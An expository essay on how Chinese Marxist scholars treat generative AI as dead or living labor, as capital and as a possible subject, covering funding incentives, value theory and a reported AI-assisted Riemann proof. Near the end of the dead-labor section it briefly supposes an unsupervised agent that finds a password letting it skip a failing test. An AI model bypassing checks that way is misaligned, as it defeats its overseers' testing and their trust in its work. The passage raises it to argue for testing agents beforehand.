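# Generative AI as labor, capital and alienation in Chinese Marxist scholarship

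## Marx's vocabulary and the Chinese scholars who use it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many Chinese academics have tried to explain such systems with concepts that Karl Marx developed to analyze nineteenth-century factories. They ask whether the software is dead or living labor, whether it creates value, who owns it, and whether it estranges people from their own work. Marxism is also the official doctrine of the Chinese Communist Party, so these scholars have the support of university schools, journals and state grants.

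Chinese Marxist scholars usually call generative AI systems "large models" (大模型). The term refers to neural networks, like those behind ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek, that are trained on very large data sets.

### The basic terms

Living labor (活劳动) is work that someone is doing now, such as a weaver's work at a handloom. Dead labor (死劳动), or objectified labor (对象化劳动), is past work fixed in a thing, such as the work of the carpenters and smiths who built the loom. "Dead" means that this work is over and that the loom stands idle until someone uses it. Xiao Feng (肖峰, 2024), in *基于马克思对象化劳动理论的人工智能大模型探究*, an article on large models as objectified labor, quotes Marx's distinction that objectified labor exists in space and living labor exists in time.

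Objectification (对象化) turns living labor into dead labor by putting human skill and purpose into a thing. Someone who compiles a dictionary for translators, for example, puts years of reading into it. Marx held that all labor does this and that it is harmless in itself. He located the harm in alienation (异化), in which people face what they make, or their own activity, as a foreign power, and he described four forms of it.

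Value (价值), as distinct from usefulness, is the labor time that a society normally needs to make a commodity, so a weaver who takes twice as long as usual does not make cloth worth twice as much. Suppose a loom took 1,000 hours to build and lasts for 1,000 bolts of cloth, so it transfers one hour of value to each bolt. If the yarn took four hours to produce and the weaver works for five, the bolt is worth ten hours: five transferred from the dead labor in the loom and yarn, and five newly created by the weaver. If the weaver's pay for those five hours buys goods that took three hours to make, the other two hours are surplus value (剩余价值), which the employer keeps. A better loom produces more cloth per hour, but on this theory it can never transfer more value than it contains. Most economists today explain prices by supply and demand instead, but the Chinese debate mostly takes place within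 Marx's theory.

Marx uses capital (资本) to mean a social relation in which owners of value hire other people's labor to end up with more value, whereas in everyday speech the word means money or machines. Xiao quotes Marx's phrase "self-expanding value" (自行增殖的价值). A loom on which a family weaves its own blankets is not capital, but the same loom becomes capital in a workshop where the owner hires a weaver and sells the cloth at a profit. A Marxist who meets a new machine therefore tends to ask who owns it and who works for whom before asking what it can do.

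A subject (主体) is the bearer of purposes who acts on the world through social practice. A translator is a subject because she decides what the translation is for and answers for its mistakes. Her dictionary is an instrument, which in Marx's scheme stands between the subject and the object she works on. Engineers use the word agent (智能体) for an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human input, but the word does not imply that the system is a subject. The two terms are easy to confuse in Chinese. Xiao at one point translates "agent" as 代理主体, literally "proxy subject", which does imply that the system is a subject.

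### How a large model comes about

Developers start by collecting text such as web pages, books and computer code. They have the network repeatedly predict the next fragment of a passage. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right fragment more likely. Xiao puts the number of parameters in such models in the hundreds of billions or trillions. At this stage the network can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so people write sample answers and rate the model's own, and developers adjust the parameters again toward the answers that raters prefer. Developers also train newer models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The human work Xiao lists includes collecting and labelling data, design, programming, tuning and "alignment" (对齐), which means fitting a model's behavior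 to what people want. He also counts the labor that went into the chips. But nobody writes the finished model's behavior line by line, and it can behave in ways that its makers did not intend.

Loss of control (失控) is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' or users' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer does not qualify if its operator can switch it off, and neither does one that helps a fraudster as the fraudster intended. Zhu Konglin (朱孔林) described something close to this in a July 2026 interview with People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), the party's newspaper, saying that AI is turning from a passive tool into a machine that makes decisions, sometimes by a logic that people cannot fully foresee. Such unpredictability makes loss of control easier to imagine, but an unpredictable system can still be easy to stop.

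### Schools, academies and journals

Much of the writing comes from schools of Marxism (马克思主义学院), which most Chinese universities now have. Tao Wenzhao (陶文昭, 2025), in *构建马克思主义学科自主知识体系的着力点*, counts more than 2,000 of these schools and over 100,000 teachers of Marxist theory and political courses. More than 100 institutions or departments can award doctorates in the field. The schools mainly teach the political theory courses that undergraduates in every subject take. "Marxist theory" became a first-level discipline only in 2005, which Tao attributes to the needs of those courses. The teaching force grew by nearly 60 percent between 2015 and November 2020, according to an education ministry figure that CCAS cites in *Number of Political and Ideological Theory Teachers Rises*. Xiao is a professor in the school of Marxism at South China University of Technology in Guangzhou.

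Marxist philosophy mostly falls outside the discipline of Marxist theory. Tao explains that Chinese academics speak of "small", "medium" and "large" Marxism. Small Marxism is the discipline of Marxist theory alone. Medium Marxism adds Marxist philosophy, political economy and scientific socialism, which belong to the disciplines of philosophy, economics and politics. Large Marxism also includes the Marxist parts of subjects like law, sociology and journalism. A professor who writes about AI and alienation may therefore work in the same department as specialists in Confucius and have little to do with the teachers of the compulsory courses. Tao complains about the barriers between these departments.

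The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS, 中国社会科学院), the state's research academy in Beijing, has its own Marxism institute. The institute's website, Marxism Research Network, carries material from two core journals, *Studies on Marxism* (马克思主义研究) and *World Socialism Studies* (世界社会主义研究). Xiao's and Tao's articles both appeared in *Studies on Marxism*. Since 2011, CASS has also run an English quarterly for readers abroad, which the British publisher Routledge distributes. CASS's *International Critical Thought* (2023) describes the quarterly's purpose as answering a call from the party's Central Committee. The debate about AI has spread well beyond Marxist periodicals, and Xiao's references include articles on ChatGPT and on living labor in general journals such as 东南学术, 南京社会科学 and 兰州学刊.

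Party schools (党校) train officials and also do research, which is openly commissioned. In *Contributing the Party School's Strength to Building China's Autonomous Knowledge System* (People's Daily, 2026), the leadership of the Central Party School wrote that "the Party School belongs to the Party". In 2025 the school listed more than 50 major concepts from Xi Jinping Thought, the doctrine named after the party leader, and assigned them for study in batches.

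In *马克思著作引用和我国马克思主义理论研究*, Meng Kai, Wang Dongbo and Bai Yun (孟, 王 and 白, 2018) examined 2,773 papers from 1998 to 2016 that cite Marx directly. The most cited works included *Capital*, the source of much of the language of value and dead labor, and the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, the main source for alienation. The frequent keywords included "Mao Zedong" and "sinicization of Marxism", which suggests that even papers citing Marx directly were often about Chinese politics.

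### What the party asks for

In April 2022 Xi Jinping visited Renmin University of China in Beijing and told scholars to build China's "autonomous knowledge system" (自主知识体系). In *构建中国自主知识体系的时代任务*, Wu Xiaoming (吴晓明, 2023) reads the slogan as a call for Chinese scholarship to leave its "apprentice state" toward foreign learning, though he considers that apprenticeship to have been necessary and fruitful. Tao reports that before 2022 the country's main database of academic papers gained fewer than ten a year with the phrase in the title, but it gained 65 in 2022, 304 in 2023 and 470 in 2024. Titles are easy to change, so the count is better evidence of how scholars present their work than of what they think.

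On May 17, 2026, the state news agency Xinhua published a new instruction from Xi to speed up the work, and Beijing Normal University's party propaganda department (北京师范大学党委宣传部) reprinted it in its weekly study bulletin, *理论学习周报* (2026). Eight days later, *Study Times* (学习时报) ran a front-page article by Renmin University's party secretary, Zhang Donggang (张东刚), *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, which applies the slogan to AI. Zhang (2026) calls AI one of the most active forms of "general intellect" (一般智力), Marx's name for society's accumulated knowledge once it works as a force of production. He argues that a leap in productive forces must also transform the superstructure, the ideas and institutions that in Marx's theory rest on the economy, and that this includes the social sciences. He concludes that scholars should use AI to build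 the knowledge system and guide AI to serve "Chinese modernization".

Zhang writes that this guidance reaches individual researchers through academic evaluation. He calls evaluation a "baton" and a "weathervane" because it settles what counts as good research, and scholars choose their topics and methods accordingly. He wants their results to be systematic and well grounded in scholarship, and to produce "signature concepts" that carry influence at home and abroad. Zhang, who heads a university, warns that researchers may rely on algorithms until their own subjectivity weakens, that machine-written text may erode originality, and that scholars with better technical access may pull further ahead. He adds that AI's part in this work must proceed "steadily, securely and under control", applying the phrase to a program of scholarship.

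Research funding also encourages scholars to use Marx's vocabulary. According to Peking University, the National Social Science Fund (国家社会科学基金) is the main source of research money in these fields, and the number of projects a university wins is a measure of its strength. The office that runs the fund works within the party's propaganda system, as Holbig (2014) described in *Shifting Ideologics of Research Funding*. Applications for 2026 must keep to the "correct political direction", according to a notice from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (上海财经大学, 2026). The fund's key research directions for the year (国家社会科学基金, 2026) start with Xi Jinping Thought and Marxist theory, and later include AI development and governance, the ethics of technology, and the effects of digital technology on employment and ways of life. A proposal to study AI through Marx therefore fits both the theoretical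 and the technological topics on the list.

Marxism's share of this money has grown. Sun Shujun and Chen Amei (孙 and 陈, 2024), in *十八大以来我国马列·科社学科研究进展*, studied 2,313 grants that the fund made to Marxism and scientific socialism between 2012 and 2021, and found that the number of grants, their share of the total and the field's rank among disciplines all rose. MacroPolo's *More Money for Marxism in China's Social Science Research* (2020) connects the increase with Xi's effort to strengthen the party's Marxist claim to legitimacy. Scholars also tie Marxism to whatever is in the news, sometimes to public disapproval. Phoebe Zhang's *Chinese academics face backlash for 'wasting' research funding* reports that funded projects on Marxism and the epidemic drew anger during a surge of Covid infections and a shortage of drugs.

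Still, grant applicants have more freedom than this might suggest. The fund publishes no list of set topics for each discipline, and applicants must write their own titles, according to Sun Yat-sen University's applicant guide, *2026年国家社会科学基金年度项目新变化解析及常见问题释疑* (2026). The grants cover 23 disciplines, and NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Social Science Grants* (2026) lists an ordinary grant at 200,000 yuan. Local funds can be stricter. The Beijing Social Science Fund (北京市社会科学基金, 2026) accepts proposals on the autonomous knowledge system only under the exact titles it has set. Such incentives partly explain why so many articles on AI open with Marx or Xi. Readers cannot judge an article's argument from these incentives, and Marxists funded by the same body can still disagree about what a machine is.

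### Marxists and philosophers of technology

Some Chinese philosophers of technology and ethicists write about AI without building on Marx. A Fudan University team under Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰, 2026), for example, published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on how risks change in an age of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its expert advisers include Duan Weiwen (段伟文) of CASS, Liu Yongmou (刘永谋) of Renmin University and Yan Hongxiu (闫宏秀) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The most useful test of whether a work is Marxist is whether its argument needs Marx's concepts; the author's employer and the opening quotations are poorer guides. Little of Xiao's article would remain without the concept of objectified labor, whereas a case for safety testing can be made without any theory of value.

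Official language often appears outside Marxist scholarship too. Yang Qingfeng sits on the editorial board of Chen Zhimin and Wu Libo's *人文社会科学智能发展蓝皮书* (陈 and 吴, 2026), a Fudan survey of AI in the humanities whose preface begins with guidance from Xi. Yang Guorong (杨国荣, 2023), also working outside Marxism, takes up the autonomous knowledge system in *建构中国自主的哲学知识体系* and approaches it through the history of Chinese philosophy, from Laozi and Confucius onward.

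Professors from schools of Marxism also discuss AI with scholars from other fields. At a Shanghai institute's symposium on AI and the sinicization of Marxism in September 2026, they shared the program with Cheng Sumei (成素梅) of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' philosophy institute and Wu Guanjun (吴冠军), a dean of politics, who compared AI to an external mitochondrion for human cognition. The Shanghai daily Wenhui Bao covered the meeting in *人工智能与马克思主义理论交叉领域，专家们都在关注什么？* (文汇报, 2026). The view that AI is a mere tool is not limited to Marxists. Zhou Guoping, of the CASS philosophy institute, told a forum in Shenzhen that AI is a tool running on data and algorithms and can never replace real human value, as Zhou Mo (2026) reported in *Embracing AI while preserving human spirit in digital age*.

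## The large model as dead labor

A large model is dead labor in the same sense as a loom, because programmers, annotators and millions of writers have already done the work that went into it. Xiao defends this classification in the first half of his 2024 article but qualifies it in the second, allowing that a model may come to count as a "new type of subject" (新型主体). Nine months later, in the same journal, Wen Xu published a version of the argument that keeps people as the subject.

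### Xiao Feng's argument

Xiao starts from Marx's description of labor as passing from motion into rest. A weaver's labor is an activity while she works and a property of the cloth once she finishes. People may then consume the cloth or use it to make something else, such as a sail. In that case the cloth is both the result of one labor process and a material condition of the next.

Xiao treats a large model as both a product and a tool of labor. As a product, it holds the finished work of the people who built it. He also counts the work of its users, because what they type can be used in later training. As a tool, the model reenters the labor process when it helps someone write a report or a program. Marx described means of production as "absorbers" (吸收器) of living labor. Xiao applies the word to models, whose training text can in principle include everything people have written. On this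 view, a student who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem is drawing on the work of teachers she will never meet. Xiao pictures such a user with millions of experts standing behind her.

Marx's examples of dead labor were mostly physical objects, whereas a model's customers pay for answers and never see the hardware. Xiao therefore shifts the emphasis from goods to services and from material to digital form. He still classifies the model as dead labor, arguing that data is a thing in a broad sense because it carries knowledge from its producers to its users.

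Xiao writes that training fixes a model's structure and parameters, after which people can store it, copy it and install it on other machines. In this respect the model resembles the loom, but he thinks it also has a liveliness that looms lack. He describes models as learning from new data without outside supervision, correcting themselves in use, and showing unexpected abilities, which he calls "emergence" (涌现).

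This description conflates using a model with training it. Most chatbots' parameters don't change during use. A chatbot can repeat a name the user gave earlier in the conversation because the earlier messages are part of its input. Developers may train a new version on such conversations, but engineers choose the data and start the training. Xiao comes close to this point in his conclusion, where he writes that "self-learning" still needs people to provide the environment, data and guidance, and that a model evolves through use and never strictly by itself.

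Xiao infers from the model's liveliness that the border between dead and living labor has blurred. When a person and a chatbot write a text together, he argues, it is hard to tell who contributed what. A teacher who answers a question in person performs living labor and a textbook contains dead labor, but a chatbot that answers the same question seems to fall in between. He adds that the border has moved throughout the history of technology as machines took over tasks from people. He also imagines a brain chip whose contribution nobody could separate from the wearer's own thinking.

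Most of these examples are not enough to support Xiao's claim. A weaver and her loom also make cloth together, and nobody can separate the loom's contribution from hers, yet the loom is still dead labor. Power looms later took over weaving from people without performing living labor. The comparison with the teacher is harder to dismiss because it concerns what the model itself does. Unlike a textbook, which gives every reader the same page, a chatbot can address the particular mistake in one student's reasoning, as a teacher can.

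Xiao goes furthest when he writes about the near future, suggesting that people may regard a model as a new type of subject, capable of living labor, once its self-learning reaches a certain level. He never says what level would be enough, so it is unclear how anyone could tell that a model had reached it. He thinks the responses of current models already go beyond dead labor, and he compares them to the activity of a digital life form, "silicon-based labor" (硅基劳动). He offers doubters a weaker claim, that the person and the model together form a "mixed subject" (混合主体). Yet on the next page he calls an unused model a "dead thing" (死物) without value or meaning.

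### Wen Xu's argument

*对象化数智劳动*, Wen Xu's (温旭, 2025) article on how large models are produced, stays closer to Marx's scheme. Wen is an assistant researcher at Fudan University's institute of Marxism, and the article is part of a project on digital capitalism supported by the National Social Science Fund. Wen quotes with approval Xiao's statement that the large model is the newest form of objectified labor. Xiao had quoted a 2023 article in which Wen wrote that ChatGPT would be mere code without intelligence if digital workers stopped monitoring and maintaining it.

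Wen's central term is "digital-intelligent labor" (数智劳动), which covers any active exchange with software that creates something in digital space, so typing a request into ChatGPT counts as labor. Wen's unusual definition of "training data" includes what users type, because it helps to train the model. The model's output, such as a text, a program or a video, is "generated data", which Wen treats as a commodity. Wen notes that data only changes its form and remains available after use, unlike yarn, which is used up in making cloth. The model itself is an accumulation of earlier digital-intelligent labor.

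Wen writes that without living labor, a model is "useless code" (无用的代码). People put their purposes into the data and set the model to work, so people are the real subject of production. Wen thinks better models will not change this, because technical progress depends on digital-intelligent labor.

Wen also claims that a model cut off from labor loses its computing power and turns back into garbled characters. Marx made a similar point in *Capital*, where he wrote that an idle machine is useless and also decays, as iron rusts and wood rots. But a file of parameters doesn't decay because it goes unused. An engineer who copies a model to a disk and loads it a year later gets the same model, which may be out of date but which the computer can still read. Only Marx's point that a machine is useless while idle applies to models.

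Wen predicts that large models will gradually detach from older social relations and become the subject (主体) that creates new ones. This fits poorly with the rest of the article, which uses the same word for people. Wen probably does not mean that models will have purposes of their own, because the surrounding passage is about capital and its rule over digital society.

### Where the two part

Without the special vocabulary, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

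1. When people finish a piece of work, its result is objectified labor.
2. A large model is the result of finished human work.
3. Objectified labor contributes to production only when living labor uses it.
4. Only people perform living labor.
5. Therefore a large model contributes to production only when people use it.

Xiao and Wen agree on the first three premises, and both assert the conclusion about today's models. They disagree about the fourth premise, that only people perform living labor. Wen treats this premise as permanent, while Xiao drops it for any future model that learns and adapts well enough and wavers about current ones. If a model performed living labor, it could put other tools to use, including other models, and the conclusion that people must be involved would no longer follow.

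The underlying disagreement is about what makes labor living. Xiao judges by the character of the activity, so a model can qualify if its responses are flexible and inventive enough. Wen judges by whose purpose the activity serves, and a model serves people's purposes. A hired weaver is a problem for Wen's criterion, because her cloth serves her employer's purpose, yet Marx counts her work as living labor. Marx would answer that she also holds the purpose in her own mind. He wrote that the worst architect differs from the best bee in picturing the building before raising it. Whether a model can have a purpose in that sense is part of the wider dispute over subjects. The dead-labor argument cannot settle it, because its fourth premise already assumes the answer.

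### Models trained on other models' output

The premise that a model is the result of finished human work seems weaker when developers train one model on text generated by another, known as synthetic data. Wen briefly allows for this, writing that depreciated "generated data" can serve as "training data" again and that further digital-intelligent labor gives it a new form.

Developers may collect synthetic data unintentionally. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and Konstantin Kakaes writes in *Transformation* (2026), a weekly Quanta Magazine column on mathematics and AI, that actual use is probably much higher. A developer who collects these papers for training collects the output of earlier models along with the work of mathematicians.

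A defender of the dead-labor view can reply that factories already used machines to build machines in Marx's day, and that a loom built this way was still dead labor because people had made the machines that built it. By the same reasoning, when developers train a model on text written by an older one, the work of the people behind the older model passes into the newer one. The same is true of longer chains of models, since people made the first model in the chain.

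That answer holds, but it weakens the idea of a store. Suppose developers ask a model for 1,000 solutions to a hard problem, a program checks them all, and 12 are right. The developers then train a new model on those 12. People wrote the problem and supplied a way to recognize a right answer, the checking program, but nobody wrote the solutions, and perhaps nobody could have. The new model may reliably solve the kind of problem that the old one nearly always got wrong. Calling the model a store suggests that someone first put in what later comes out, which didn't happen in this case.

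If every chain counts as stored human labor, however long it grows and however little anyone adds along the way, then every model is dead labor by definition. The premise then can't be used to explain how one model differs from another.

### An agent that works unattended

Suppose a manager writes a one-page instruction on Monday, and an AI agent works until Thursday rebuilding the company's billing software. It splits the job into parts, tests its code, and drops an approach that fails and tries another, all without anyone checking on it. If a model contributes to production only when people use it, then somebody's living labor must be using the agent even on Tuesday night.

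The manager is the obvious candidate for the living labor, but the manager's work ended on Monday, and Marx calls finished work dead labor. Technicians are keeping the data center running, and Wen's 2023 remark about monitoring and maintenance would suggest that theirs is the living labor. But they would do the same work if the agent were writing poems, so their labor explains why the agent runs but not why it produces billing software. The company's accountants may use the software on Friday, or the company may cancel the project, but the agent will have written the software in either case.

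Something similar has already happened in mathematics. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) summarizes Quanta's reporting that OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. The person who typed the prompt was working in Wen's sense. But it is odd to say that this labor "used" the model the way a weaver uses a loom, since the weaver has to be present throughout the weaving.

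A washing machine also runs unattended, but its makers set the sequence of steps in advance, so their past labor does account for what it is doing after 40 minutes. The agent's developers trained it and the manager gave it a goal, but nobody set its steps, which depended on the results of its tests along the way.

Wen also writes that large models turn human labor power, which tires and varies, into stable computing power that can keep running on its own. This fits the case better than the remark about useless code. On this view, the agent is autonomous, and its autonomy is a new form of people's labor power. Xiao would also have to extend his account to cover such an agent. He says that models come into being, work and evolve in "human-machine interaction" (人机交互), and he has in mind chatbots that wait for the next question. An agent that deals with no human being for three days hardly fits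 that description, although it would support his view that the border is moving.

The claim about purpose holds up best. The manager chose the overall goal of new billing software, but the agent chose many smaller goals, such as which part of the old program to replace first. An employer who orders cloth has not woven it, so setting a general purpose is not enough to count as doing the work. Wen offers no rule for how detailed the purpose must be.

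### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which computers can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. The communities, which maintain Lean and its mathematical library, had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

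No past work contained this proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls the mathematician Terence Tao's remark in March that resolving the hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to the "new ideas" in the proof, which mathematicians are still working to understand.

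The proof undercuts some of the claims Chinese writers had made about the limits of models. At the start of 2025, Wen called their mathematical reasoning fragile and cited a study by Apple researchers in which performance fell as problems gained more clauses. In June 2026 Cai Hengjin (蔡恒进, 2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, made a broader argument in *智能机器人如何从工具迈向操作性主体*. Cai draws on Laozi, who contrasted learning, which adds something every day, with following the Way, which takes something away. In Cai's account, AI adds by recombining what civilization has written down, while physicists take away everyday impressions until only an equation is left. Cai concludes that an AI system can write a poem more antique in flavor than Li Bai's but cannot yet discover a law of physics. The proof doesn't refute that conclusion about physics, since a theorem is not a law of physics. It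 does count against Cai's wider claim that AI always stays within existing frameworks of thought, unless the framework is so wide that it includes all of mathematics.

A Marxist can still point to a great deal of past labor in the proof. Torres reports that, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, its argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has used AI models to help draft a guide to the proof, which includes a census of the published results it uses. The proof also took living labor. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and Quanta Magazine contrasts the proof with other recent AI results because it seems to have needed his expertise. In this respect the Riemann proof fits Xiao and Wen's account much better than the unattended agent does, because a person made it using a tool that embodies other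 people's work.

Mathematicians have made a similar argument without drawing on Marx. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that thousands of them have signed since June 2026, holds that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". Wen likewise complains that users see only the generated data and overlook the labor hidden behind it. But the declaration is about credit and responsibility. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, made a finer distinction when he discussed an earlier result, OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. He observed that the model had used highly non-trivial mathematics by humans, but he thought it was right that nobody had credited the solution itself to a human.

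Earlier work alone cannot explain the Riemann proof, because number theorists had access to the same 50 years of published work and had not found it. A mathematician who proves a theorem without AI also builds on predecessors, and nobody concludes that the theorem is merely their stored labor. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. In a logical sense, those axioms already contained the result, but they also contain every other theorem that anyone will ever derive from them, including those that no one has worked on yet.

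Xiao quotes Marx's remark that reproducing a piece of science takes very little labor compared with the original discovery. This explains why a chatbot can give a student a known proof in seconds, but not the Riemann proof, because there was no original discovery to reproduce. The remark better fits what happened next. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it a day later. By then the long proof was a finished piece of work that people and models could draw on.

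### Where a model came from and what it can do

Stored past labor explains part of what models can do, and more of it tends to improve their knowledge and fluency. A model can translate French because people wrote French and translated it, but it can provide little information about a village that nobody has described. Wen reports that training data has grown a hundredfold since 2020, to around ten trillion tokens (fragments of text), and links this growth to better conversation and some capacity for logical reasoning.

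Wen's figures on mathematics are harder to explain in this way. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 13 percent of the problems and its later model o1-preview solved 83 percent. Wen attributes o1's skill partly to a training database of trillions of items and partly to reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model try tasks and adjust it toward the attempts that succeed. The database is a store of earlier work, but reinforcement learning is a method, which can succeed or fail with the same amount of human work behind it. Two teams could spend equal hours on programming and labelling, and only one might produce a capable model.

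Xiao's account has a similar gap. He calls the collective intelligence condensed in a model the final source of its "magic" (魔力), but he also says that models develop abilities beyond human expectation. If the programmers, annotators and writers neither had an ability nor expected it, a full record of their work would not have been enough to predict it, and the term "emergence" does not explain where it came from.

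Marx distinguished a tool's history from its working properties. He remarked in *Capital* that people think of the cutler when a knife is blunt, but not when it cuts well. Wen similarly says that the properties a model acquired through past labor are now its own, and that it works by means of them. A paragraph later, though, Wen complains that users mistake the model's functions for properties of the model itself. The two statements are compatible only if the first is about which properties the model has and the second is about where they came from.

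The past labor that went into a model matters to anyone asking who should own it or share in its profits. But a manager who plans to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know what it will do if a test keeps failing, or if it finds a password that would let it skip the test. She can learn something about that by trying the agent in such situations beforehand, but very little from knowing how many people labelled its training data.

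## Whether a machine can create value

If a large model is dead labor, Marx's theory implies that it can pass on the value it already has but cannot create new value. Many Chinese Marxists defend this conclusion for generative AI, but some reject it.

Marx calls a thing's usefulness its use-value (使用价值). He distinguishes concrete labor (具体劳动), the specific kind of work that makes a particular useful thing, such as translating or weaving, from abstract labor (抽象劳动), which is an amount of human effort regardless of kind. Work creates value only as abstract labor, so a machine can produce any number of useful things without creating value.

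Constant capital (不变资本) is what a firm spends on machines, materials and software, such as the weaver's loom and yarn. These pass their value on to the product unchanged. Variable capital (可变资本) is what the firm spends on wages. It varies because workers add more value than they are paid.

### A firm that replaces its translators

Suppose a firm translates product manuals and sells a batch of 100 for 100,000 yuan. It spends 60,000 yuan on constant capital and 20,000 on wages. The translators add 40,000 yuan of value, of which 20,000 covers their wages and 20,000 is surplus value. The firm therefore gains 20,000 yuan on an outlay of 80,000, a profit rate of 25 percent.

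The firm now brings in a large model and dismisses most of the translators. It spends 90 on constant capital and 5 on wages, and it produces 150 manuals in the same time. The remaining staff add 10 in new value, of which 5 covers their wages and 5 is surplus, so the larger batch is worth 90 + 5 + 5 = 100. The value of one manual drops from 1,000 yuan to about 667. If the firm sold at that price, it would make a profit of 5 on an outlay of 95, or about 5 percent.

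The first firm to adopt the model can gain from it, even though those figures would give firms no reason to want it. Value depends on the labor that society normally needs, so a manual still sells for 1,000 yuan while other firms employ translators. The first firm to adopt the model therefore takes in 150 yuan and keeps 55.

| | Before the model | First firm to adopt it | After all firms adopt it |
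|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Constant capital | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Wages | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Sales | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Profit | 20 | 55 | 5 |
| Profit rate | 25% | 58% | 5% |

Marxists call the additional 50 "extra surplus value" (超额剩余价值). Li Songling (李松龄, 2024) describes it in *人工智能社会个别劳动与社会劳动的转换逻辑* as capital's incentive to develop and use AI. The extra surplus value disappears once competitors buy models too. A competitor that keeps its translators after the price has fallen to 667 yuan takes in 67 for a batch that cost 80, so it has to buy a model or close. All the firms end up worse off than at the start, even though each acted sensibly.

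While the first firm is ahead, its payroll shrinks and its income grows, which looks like less labor creating more value. *人工智能时代"活劳动"减少与价值量增加矛盾吗?* (2024) calls this apparent contradiction a temporary and isolated effect of uneven productivity. Marx explained such cases by counting exceptionally productive labor as multiplied labor. The remaining staff's work, which would normally add 10, counts as 60 until other firms catch up, and then the same work adds 10 again. This is consistent, because value is a social average and a slow weaver's hours are worth less by the same rule. But it means that "labor created the extra value" is a statement about accounting, since the model caused the extra manuals.

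The fall to 5 percent also depends on the numbers chosen for the example. The profit rate is *s* / (*c* + *v*), where *s* is surplus value, *c* constant capital and *v* wages. Dividing through by *v* gives (*s*/*v*) / (*c*/*v* + 1). The ratio *c*/*v*, which Marxists call the organic composition of capital, has risen from 3 to 18 in the example. Larry Liu (2025), citing Michael Heinrich, notes in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* that a higher *s*/*v* can offset such a rise. Here it could offset only part of it, because even if the remaining staff worked for nothing, the surplus would be 10 on an outlay of 90, or 11 percent. Cheaper computing could raise the rate further, returning it to 25 percent if the constant capital cost 15.

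Firms may also be unable to cut staff that far. In *中國電商平台客服的人工智能應用研究*, Fan Lulu and Han Jingying (范璐璐 and 韓晶瑩, 2025) used interviews and participant observation to study customer service at Chinese online shops. They found that AI could replace people in answering routine questions but could not handle complicated requests. Shops that relied on it heavily risked harming both the production of value and its "realization" through sale. This obstacle came from the limits of the software at the time, so better software may remove it.

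### The case that AI creates no value

In *Autonomous Labor or Automatic Production?* (自主劳动还是自动生产?), Fan Wenxin (范文欣, 2024) of Fudan University's school of Marxism asks whether ChatGPT and the video generator Sora perform labor or only run automatically. Fan argues that AI is an intelligent machine, not an intelligent person, and that it produces use-values such as texts and videos but creates neither value nor surplus value.

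In Fan's account, companies still gain from AI because it helps them extract relative surplus value. Better machines cheapen the goods that workers live on, so workers need less of the day to cover their living costs. If a weaver works five hours and the work needed to cover those costs falls from three hours to two, her employer's share grows from two hours to three. Fan can thus explain why a firm wants a machine that creates no value. Fan's main argument is weaker because nobody in this dispute thinks ChatGPT is a person, so the argument depends entirely on the premise that only persons create value.

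Cheng Meng (程萌, 2026) defends that premise in *劳动力商品化与智能时代的"知识价值论"批判* against the "knowledge theory of value", according to which knowledge has become the source of value in an intelligent economy. Cheng Meng replies that this mistakes the larger role of knowledge for a new source of value. A good glossary may let a translator finish twice as many pages in a day, but on Marx's theory a day's work still adds the same total value, spread over more pages.

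The labor theory of value has been open to revision about whose labor counts. After Jiang Zemin, then the party leader, called in 2001 for deeper study of labor and value under socialism, Cheng Enfu (程恩富, 2001) argued in *科学地认识和发展劳动价值论* that private owners create value when they manage productive firms. He did not extend this to all service work, whereas Li now wants service-sector work to count as productive. Cheng held that technology, however, creates no value apart from living labor.

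In *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* (2021), written before ChatGPT, Wang Shuixing (王水兴) warns that admitting AI can fully replace human labor would negate Marx's theory. Wang also doubts full replacement because AI runs on data that people produce, and a factory with an empty shop floor still has engineers in its control center. Wang adds that machines are not consumers, so mass unemployment would leave nobody to buy the goods.

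The warning is mistaken, because an economy in which machines did all the work would not contradict the labor theory. The theory would imply that the products had no value, however useful they were.

### Profit without workers

In *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思*, Yu Tianyu (于天宇, 2025) of Jilin University uses Marx's formulas to state the opposing case before answering it. A capitalist turns money (G, for the German *Geld*) into commodities (W, for *Ware*) and then into more money (G′). Marx attributes the increase to the workers, whose labor makes the finished commodities worth more than the capitalist paid for labor and materials. If G′ is still larger than G without workers, the increase arose either in the sale, which breaks Marx's rule that equal values exchange, or in production, which would mean that AI creates surplus value.

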